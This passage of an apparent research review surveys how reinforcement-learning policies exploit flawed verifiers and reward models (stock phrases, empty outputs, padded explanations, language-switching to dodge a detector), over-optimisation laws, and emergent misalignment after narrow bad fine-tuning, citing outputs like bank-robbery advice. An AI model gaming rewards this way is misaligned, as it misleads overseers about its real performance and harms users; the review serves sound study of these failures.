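Tightening a verifier can make training worse, even when it lowers the initial error rate. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted nearly right answers and made it accept errors on one side only. For a right answer of 200 and a 10% margin, the original verifier accepts anything from 180 to 220, and the tighter one accepts only 200 to 220. The tighter verifier makes strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo.

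The researchers attribute this to a steady push towards overestimating or underestimating. A policy that can't yet calculate exactly is most likely to be rewarded if it aims for the middle of the accepted range. That middle is the right answer with the original verifier but 210 with the tighter one, so under the tighter verifier the policy gets more reward by being consistently wrong.

In the opposite case, a verifier rejected nearly every correct answer and still did little damage. It gave no reward to any output that a language detector classified as English. Because the models initially wrote almost entirely in English, its false-negative rate was close to 100% and *J* was close to zero.

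Both models found a way around it. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the detector. They then earned rewards for right answers and improved much as usual, but later. The verifier had never rewarded a wrong answer, so the policy could raise its reward only by finding right answers that the verifier would accept. However, accuracy doesn't measure every effect of these workarounds, and an English-speaking user would probably consider the switch to Chinese a problem in addition to the delay.

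False negatives do lasting harm when the policy can't avoid them. If a verifier rejected every answer to geometry problems, the policy couldn't avoid this by changing the language or format of its answers, and it would learn nothing from those problems.

Flaws can also interact. One version combined the rule against English with the flaw that accepted "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly", and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely. Both models faced the same two flaws, so the verifier's faults alone could not have predicted both results.

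### Judges and checkers that nobody sabotaged

Planted flaws are useful for measurement, but Gupta and Joshi describe several cases in which policies found flaws that nobody had planted. With one language-model judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase. With another, training on mathematics collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly onto empty outputs that the judge accepted, and the habit was firmly established within about 170 steps. All ten runs used the same kind of judge, so whether a policy finds a flaw can depend partly on luck. A developer who tried the judge once could easily have had one of the five good runs and seen no problem.

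Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are very rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect.

The evidence for this comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several main results rest on a single run. Model family may well matter, because in one study Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a flaw even after training on examples that included the exploit, while two Qwen models adopted it. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools.

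Choosing a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of outputs can lead to the wrong choice. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) first examined rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but they rejected about 14% of right answers, often because of an unexpected format. Adding a small language model to review the rejections raised the policy's best average score from 55.0% to 57.3%.

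The researchers then trained the reviewing model to judge answers more accurately. The retrained model did better on the fixed test, but the policy learned to exploit it and peaked at only 55.6%. When Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with empty or garbled text, those that wrote out their reasoning before judging were easy to fool. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were much more robust, and when one of them supplied the reward, the policy didn't exploit it.

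### Testing a verifier before training

A better test would look for the errors that training is likely to reinforce. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried such a test in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program could score every output exactly. A language model had to cite the details of a request that explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked it.

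One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited details were enough to determine the decision. An explanation that cites nearly everything always passes that check, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. The faulty verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact score raised the true score to 0.87.

Another verifier used an outdated copy of the rules with one rule missing. Deleting an important rule can change 10% of all decisions, yet policies trained with such a verifier reached true scores of 0.88 and 0.84, about as high as with the exact verifier. The outdated verifier gave many explanations the wrong score but usually still ranked the better of two higher, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on that ranking.

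The test therefore measures how often a verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, and whether it tends to score too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these two measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow. Verifiers that scored too high and ranked badly did the most damage per ranking error. These results partly counter the pessimism of Egashira and colleagues, who found that initial error rates couldn't predict the outcome.

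The test didn't predict how much damage to expect. The padding flaw caused a drop of about 0.22 in the first set of runs, but between 0.02 and 0.10 when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models. The test also worked partly because the test set included padded explanations. A developer who hadn't thought of padding might have left them out and judged the verifier safe.

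When a developer knows of several flaws, those shared across many problems are usually the most urgent to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from their multiplication verifier. One made the verifier reject a single wrong answer that it had accepted on every problem, and the other made it reject wrong answers specific to individual problems. The first repair left the policy 8 percentage points more accurate than the second, and 38 points more accurate when training used larger updates.

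### Occasional correct rewards

A developer may have a reliable verifier, such as a panel of experts, that is too expensive to use at every step. To test whether occasional use would be enough, Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty verifiers and the perfect one. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps mostly removed the plateaus, and the remaining effect was closer to a delay. With "python", training on that schedule still collapsed, only slightly later. Using the perfect verifier every second step prevented the collapse, but that may be too expensive to be practical.

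In most cases the policy kept the trigger and came to include it in nearly every output, while also learning to answer correctly. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so only the steps with the perfect verifier still changed the policy. An unneeded "Certainly" is a minor flaw in a policy that answers correctly, but the same remedy would be less satisfactory if the remaining habit were flattery, or writing code that only appears to run.

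Correct information must come from a source other than the faulty verifier. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations with the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is right, and in the other some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it produces the same outputs, rewards and updates in both, and no program that analyses those records can distinguish the two situations. A person who reads the outputs and notices that they are empty is in effect a second verifier, and so can distinguish them.

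The researchers also tested how many extra checks a policy might need. A small Qwen model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. The researchers then checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely, which raised accuracy to 95.2%. All or nearly all the errors came from copying the hint, which probably explains why a quarter was enough. If a model learned many unrelated tricks, random checks would catch the common ones early but could miss a rare one until it became common.

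## How optimisation turns a small average error into a large loss

Random checks can miss a rare error, but that error can decide the outcome if the search is strong enough. Suppose a program must choose one of 1,000 actions whose true values range evenly from 0 to 1. The reward is exactly right for 999 of them, but it gives the worst action, which is worth 0, a score of 1.1. A program that takes the highest-scoring action will therefore take the worst one, even though the average error is only 0.0011. The reward still ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, and someone who checked 100 actions at random would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

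The standard measure of this loss is regret, which is the true reward of the best available policy minus the true reward of the policy in use. The regret here is 1, the largest possible. A policy that chose actions at random would have an average regret of 0.5. Average error weights each action by its share of the test data, whereas regret depends only on the actions the policy takes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that covers such cases. They call a reward hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, but the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. In the example, if the starting policy chooses at random, the correlation is 0.99 and the reward is hackable.

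### A few corrupt states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that move between states and observe a reward in each one. In some states the observed reward differs from the true reward. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

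Without further assumptions, no agent can do well in every such world. Each world has a mirror image in which the true rewards are reversed, so that a state worth 0.9 in one is worth 0.1 in the other, but the corruption makes the observed rewards identical. An agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its gains in one are offset by equal losses in the other. As a result, its worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

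Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by allowing only two corrupt states, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and requiring at least half the states to be worth at least half the maximum reward. Two kinds of agent still had a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step with *n* states, or 0.999 with 1,000 states.

The first agent maximises the observed reward, so it can stay forever in a single corrupt state with a perfect score. The second allows for corruption and treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best. It knows that two rewards may be wrong but not which two, so its observations are also consistent with a world in which the state it chose is nearly worthless and the one that looks worst is the best.

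Better information does help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it can't check a faulty sensor there against another source. A robot that can ask someone in the kitchen about the shower has that second source. Everitt and colleagues prove that, when at most *q* states are corrupt, an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, at most *q* of the observations are wrong, so the majority is right. In both cases, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

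With two corrupt states, observing from five places is enough. But the proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent observes from, so it doesn't cover a mistaken belief that everyone shares about showers.

### Low training error and high regret

Developers usually measure a reward model's error on one set of replies, then use the model to train a policy that writes different ones. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough error on the first set guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the data. For any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret.

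Suppose a program makes a single choice among actions that each make up at least a share *d* of the test data, and the reward's average error on that data is ε. The program chooses wrongly only if the reward overrates the chosen action or underrates the best one. Those two errors add up to at most ε/*d*, so the regret is at most ε/*d* too. With 1,000 equally common actions, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word replies, so *d* is at most 10⁻³⁰ and no achievable error is low enough for the same guarantee.

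A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards rare outputs. If the program starts by choosing at random among the 1,000 actions, the usual formula for the best policy gives these results:

| Penalty strength β | Chance of the bad action | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
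| 0.05 | 13% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 88% | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 1.10 | 0.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the average score rises, but the true value peaks when β is just under 0.1 and then falls sharply. A developer who saw only the score would have no reason to stop weakening the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, training on an inaccurate reward still improves the policy a great deal.

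Fluri and colleagues prove that low error can still lead to high regret under such penalties. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two possible outputs, where training with a KL penalty lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

### Selecting on true value plus error

A reward model is more likely to misjudge every reply a little than to misjudge one badly. Suppose its score is

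*U* = *V* + *X*,

where *V* is the reply's true value and *X* is an error. Let *V* and *X* be independent and follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. If a reply scores *u*, how much of that is true value? Since *V* and *X* have the same distribution, they have the same expected value given the total, and their expected values must add up to *u*. So

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u*/2.

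When the true value *V* and the error *X* have equal variance, the expected true value keeps rising with the score, at half the rate. If the variances differ, the fraction is Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)), so when the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the expected true value rises a tenth as fast as the score.

This applies directly to best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest score. With 1,000 replies and a perfect reward, the chosen reply would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in true value. If the reward's errors vary as much as the true values do, the chosen reply scores about 4.6 of those standard deviations above average, but its true value is only about 2.3 above. The score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but the developer still gets 71% of the gain from a perfect reward.

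The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose *V* is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the chance that *X* exceeds a large number *x* is 1/*x*³. The error exceeds 10 about once in 1,000 replies, and the true value exceeds 10 about once in 10²³. Almost every reply that scores above 10 therefore does so because of its error, and its true value is about average. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls back towards the average for all replies.

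*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The outcome depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. If *V* and *X* had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the argument from symmetry would still give *u*/2. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation as useful when the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail grows relatively heavier, optimisation becomes useless and can eventually become harmful.

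A KL penalty doesn't prevent the heavy-tailed failure. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Raising the probability of a rare kind of output from *p* to *a* adds about *a* × log(*a*/*p*) to the divergence. With the error above, outputs that score over a million have a starting probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces one of them once in 100,000 replies gains at least 10 points of average score, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 replies can stay unchanged, so the true value barely changes. If scores were normally distributed, a divergence that small could raise the average by at most 0.025 standard deviations.

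Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. However, they think independence probably fails in practice. They note that their heavy-tailed proof shows only that policies exploiting the error exist, and training might not find them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the problem.

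To see which case applies, they examined the scores of two public reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. Scores for chatbot text looked roughly normal, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of about 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

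A heavy tail can also be too weak to matter at the number of samples a developer uses. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-*n* with up to 512 samples. As *n* grew, the true value kept rising when errors were normally distributed, but rose and then fell when their tails were very heavy. For one type of error with a tail only slightly heavier than normal, the predicted downturn lay beyond 512 samples. A test with few samples can therefore look safe even when using more samples would do harm.

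Normal scores can also cause a downturn when the spread depends on whether the answer is right. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a reward that gives right answers a higher average score but gives wrong answers more variable ones. The best wrong answer eventually catches up with the best right one, at roughly

*n*\* = exp((*m*_R − *m*_W)² / (2(*s*_W − *s*_R)²)),

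where *m* is the average score and *s* the standard deviation for right (R) and wrong (W) answers. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, a lead of one point for right answers lasts until about 7 samples, and a lead of two points until about 3,000.

### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them gold scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised replies against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

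The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- for best-of-*n*, *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*).

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

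Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the true value would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, for example, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so they could be optimised further before the true value fell. Reward models of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

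Two findings were unexpected. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this second finding may depend on their training settings. Their results also do not measure any difference between the gold model and what people want.

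Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The 2022 formula predicts something similar, since splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds adds *b* × *d* × log *k* to the final score.

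*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* works out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. In its mathematical model, the true reward can improve by at most

σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among replies, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of replies in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may exploit the reward model's errors.

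If *p* is close to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the possible gain by only about 40%. In the experiments, the best gold score closely followed the square root of log *M* from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although log *M* fitted nearly as well. The experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model, so they don't show whether the same limit holds when training changes the model.

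In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with one to two billion parameters. The gold score, the average of scores from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. But the reward used in training kept rising, and by the end 41% to 66% of its gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. In one run this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse in the gold score.

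The plateau hid large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked the policies 300 factual questions and about 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels. They used two reward models that were equally accurate on held-out pairs:

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about things that don't exist |
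|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | (Before training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | (Before training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident detail, so the policies trained against it invented more details. The Llama model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, so its policies explained how to look things up instead of answering. Neither model penalised agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, but the policies didn't agree more often, because agreement scored no higher than disagreement.

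### When a more accurate reward teaches more slowly

An inexact reward can also do better than an exact one, at least for a while, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Suppose one reward model always scores the better of two replies 0.001 higher. Another ranks a random quarter of comparisons the wrong way round, but always separates the replies by a full point. On average, the second model scores the better reply 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 higher, so its push towards that reply is 500 times as strong.

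Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over its outputs. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every output, that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow while training on an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate reward is fast because it scores one good output much higher than everything else, even if it ranks the rest wrongly.

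They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. One reward ranked every pair correctly but shrank the differences between scores. Training on it improved the policy more slowly than training on learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly but had about three to six times the variance. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on some of the learned models improved the policy more than training on the true reward.

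The advantage didn't last with longer training on a learned reward, because the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance didn't help if the reward was too inaccurate. Training on one public reward model produced the largest rise in that model's own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward. The best reward model also varied between policies, because a reward model that separates one policy's outputs well may give another policy's outputs nearly equal scores.

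The effect depends on the training method. In best-of-*n* sampling, only the ranking of responses matters, so a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice. The main experiments used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. That division enlarges small differences between rewards, so it may reduce the harm from low variance.

### When weak optimisation is enough

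A developer who can't remove the errors can optimise the score less hard. Everitt and colleagues analyse a quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from the actions that score above a threshold. In the example with 1,000 actions, a threshold of 0.968 leaves about 32 good actions and the bad one. The expected true value is about 0.95, compared with 0 for an agent that picks the top-scoring action.

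In general, if a fraction *f* of states is corrupt and high rewards are as common as in their easy setting, the best threshold is 1 − √*f* and the regret is at most

1 − (1 − √*f*)².

When 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. The agent gives up a little reward so that one corrupt state can't determine the outcome.

Quantilising works only if good options greatly outnumber overrated ones. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a small grid with one corrupt square and up to four good squares worth 0.9 each. With four good squares, a standard learner earned an average true reward of 0.01, while the quantilisers earned 0.67 to 0.77. With one good square, the quantilisers earned 0.05 to 0.38, and results varied widely between runs.

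Best-of-*n* has a similar limit because it can't make any output more than *n* times as likely as before. If one in a million of a model's replies is harmful but overrated, the best of 16 will be such a reply at most 16 times in a million. This limit also makes heavy-tailed rewards less damaging, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of rewards, best-of-*n* avoids the severe failure that a KL penalty allows. But a small *n* is useful only if the model already writes good replies fairly often, and the guarantees in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) depend on how well the starting model covers good replies.

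Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit of this kind, so the developer must decide when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping point for a reward known to lie within a certain angle of the true one, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. Training stops just before any possible true reward within that angle could start to fall. This is safe but often too cautious, because most of the possible true rewards would have kept rising. The developer also needs a reliable estimate of the angle, which is hard to get for something as vague as the helpfulness of a reply.

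Occasional checks against a better "gold" reward allow somewhat more optimisation. Wang and colleagues used the gold reward in place of the ordinary one on a random share of replies and added a penalty for overrated replies. When they raised the share from 2% to 20% and lowered the penalty correspondingly, the policy's win rate in comparisons rose by about 4 percentage points. Rare checks with heavy penalties were barely better than no checks.

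A safe amount of optimisation for one system may be too much for a more capable one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong goal causes a catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. The right limit also depends on how much harm the worst outputs can do. An error rate of sixteen in a million may be acceptable when the errors are a chatbot's rude replies, but may not be when they are deleted databases.

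## Small amounts of bad data with wide effects

A language model can learn to misbehave from bad answers, without exploiting any reward, and the misbehavior can spread to subjects those answers didn't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Later estimates of how much bad data it takes range from 1% of the training set to more than 75%.

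### How large a share it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on wrong advice about health, law, money or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The researchers then kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. They asked each model 44 varied questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

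Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. The researchers also tracked a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the network's internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. This feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero, so the thresholds depend partly on how sensitive the test is.

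Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers and found it more tolerant of bad data, but they give conflicting accounts of what happens when 10% to 25% of the data is bad. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, used a milder measure, checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives when asked neutrally.

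| Study | Model | Bad data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Health advice | Mild misalignment at 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Mild misalignment at 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Finance, health or legal advice | Noticeable misalignment only above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Code | None in any mixture |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Medical advice | Honesty score 25% lower at 1% |
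| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice | Honesty score 8% lower at 1% |

The 1% results should be treated with caution. On a separate test of deception, Llama's rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Much of this variation is probably chance.

The effect also depends on the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of either secure or insecure code. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In one test, models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. In five of seven affected runs,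 the model had learned at least 90% of the narrow task before it became misaligned, so stopping early would have avoided most of the harm. Early stopping also helps against random label errors, for a similar reason.

Smaller models are more vulnerable to bad advice than to bad code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 had misalignment rates of 21.7% after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after dangerous sports advice, and that insecure code had no clear effect. The sports advice was the most openly harmful of the four datasets, so the harmfulness of the examples doesn't predict how far their effects spread.

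### Adding good data, deleting bad data and correcting it

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B only on bad answers, then repeated the training with 5% ordinary instruction data added. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. Each figure comes from one run.

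| Bad data | General questions, bad data only | General questions, 5% good data added | Same domain, bad data only | Same domain, 5% good data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 51.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 4.4% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |

A small amount of good data removed most of the misalignment on general questions, but the model kept giving bad advice in the domain it had been trained on.

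Other mixtures worked less well. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and 28.5% of its answers to general questions were still misaligned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) likewise finds that adding chat data doesn't eliminate misalignment, and that the subject of the bad advice matters far more than the added chat. Both studies used a different source of chat data and a different training setup from Kaczér and colleagues, so it is unclear why the results disagree.

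Epifano also compared deleting bad answers with correcting them. Deleting half of them lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while replacing that same half with correct answers to the same questions lowered it to 14.1%. The share of bad data can't explain the difference, because correcting just a quarter of the bad answers left a larger share of bad data than deleting half of them (37.5% versus 33%) but produced a lower misalignment rate (19.5% versus 26.3%).

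The correction itself seems to matter, because rewording some of the bad answers without correcting them brought no clear benefit. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to other medical questions gave an intermediate rate of 23.1%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some bad examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones for one model aren't the worst for another.

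### Why bad answers don't cancel

Random labels cancel because they push a network in different directions. Harmful answers push it in the same direction, and good answers do surprisingly little to resist. Suppose a model gives bad medical advice 1% of the time, and 1,500 of its 6,000 training answers are bad. Under the simple rule used earlier for Ana's cats, each bad answer pushes the chance of bad advice up by 0.99 and each good one pushes it down by 0.01. The total is

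1,500 × 0.99 − 4,500 × 0.01 = 1,440.

The model already answers much as the good examples do, so it learns little from them until it starts giving bad advice more often. The effects of the good and bad examples balance only when the model's chance of giving bad advice reaches 25%.

This explains why the model learns to give bad medical advice, but not why it recommends robbing banks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Strengthening one of these characters makes all the bad answers more likely at once, along with the character's other habits. When the researchers artificially raised the toxic persona feature's activity in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned. Lowering the feature's activity in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

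*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of the network before any training on bad data, which supports the idea that the trait was already there.

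Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found no general direction of misalignment that carries over from one misaligned model to another, and report that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. They regard it as a predictable form of generalisation that depends on the training data, including its format.

If bad answers cause harm outside their own task because they are consistent, random wrong answers should cause less. The evidence on this is indirect. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found that random label errors mainly changed the layers that hold task information, but it didn't test whether the models misbehaved outside the task.

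Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested this with answers that were wrong but harmless. They sorted wrong solutions to maths problems into five levels, from nearly correct to nonsensical, and trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each level. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Trivia, cooking and sports showed the same trend. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had found the training answers less believable.

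Harmful content is therefore not necessary for wide effects. But these weren't random errors in Ana's sense, because every answer in the training set was wrong. Although the mistakes differed, a single habit of giving answers that the model represents as false would fit them all. That habit would fit Ana's labels badly, since 70% of them are right.

The researchers also taught models one false fact at a time, using two kinds of training data. The first came from a model told to assert the fact without admitting that it was false, and the second from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Models trained on the first kind were more misaligned the more strongly their internal activity still favoured the true version. This correlation across 12 facts doesn't prove that the conflict between the training data and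 the model's internal activity causes the misalignment. A safety filter that caught most openly harmful advice flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, so such data is hard to screen out.

### When a cue marks the bad examples

Mixing good data with bad can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

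They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, answering as a Python string | GPT-4.1, answering as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

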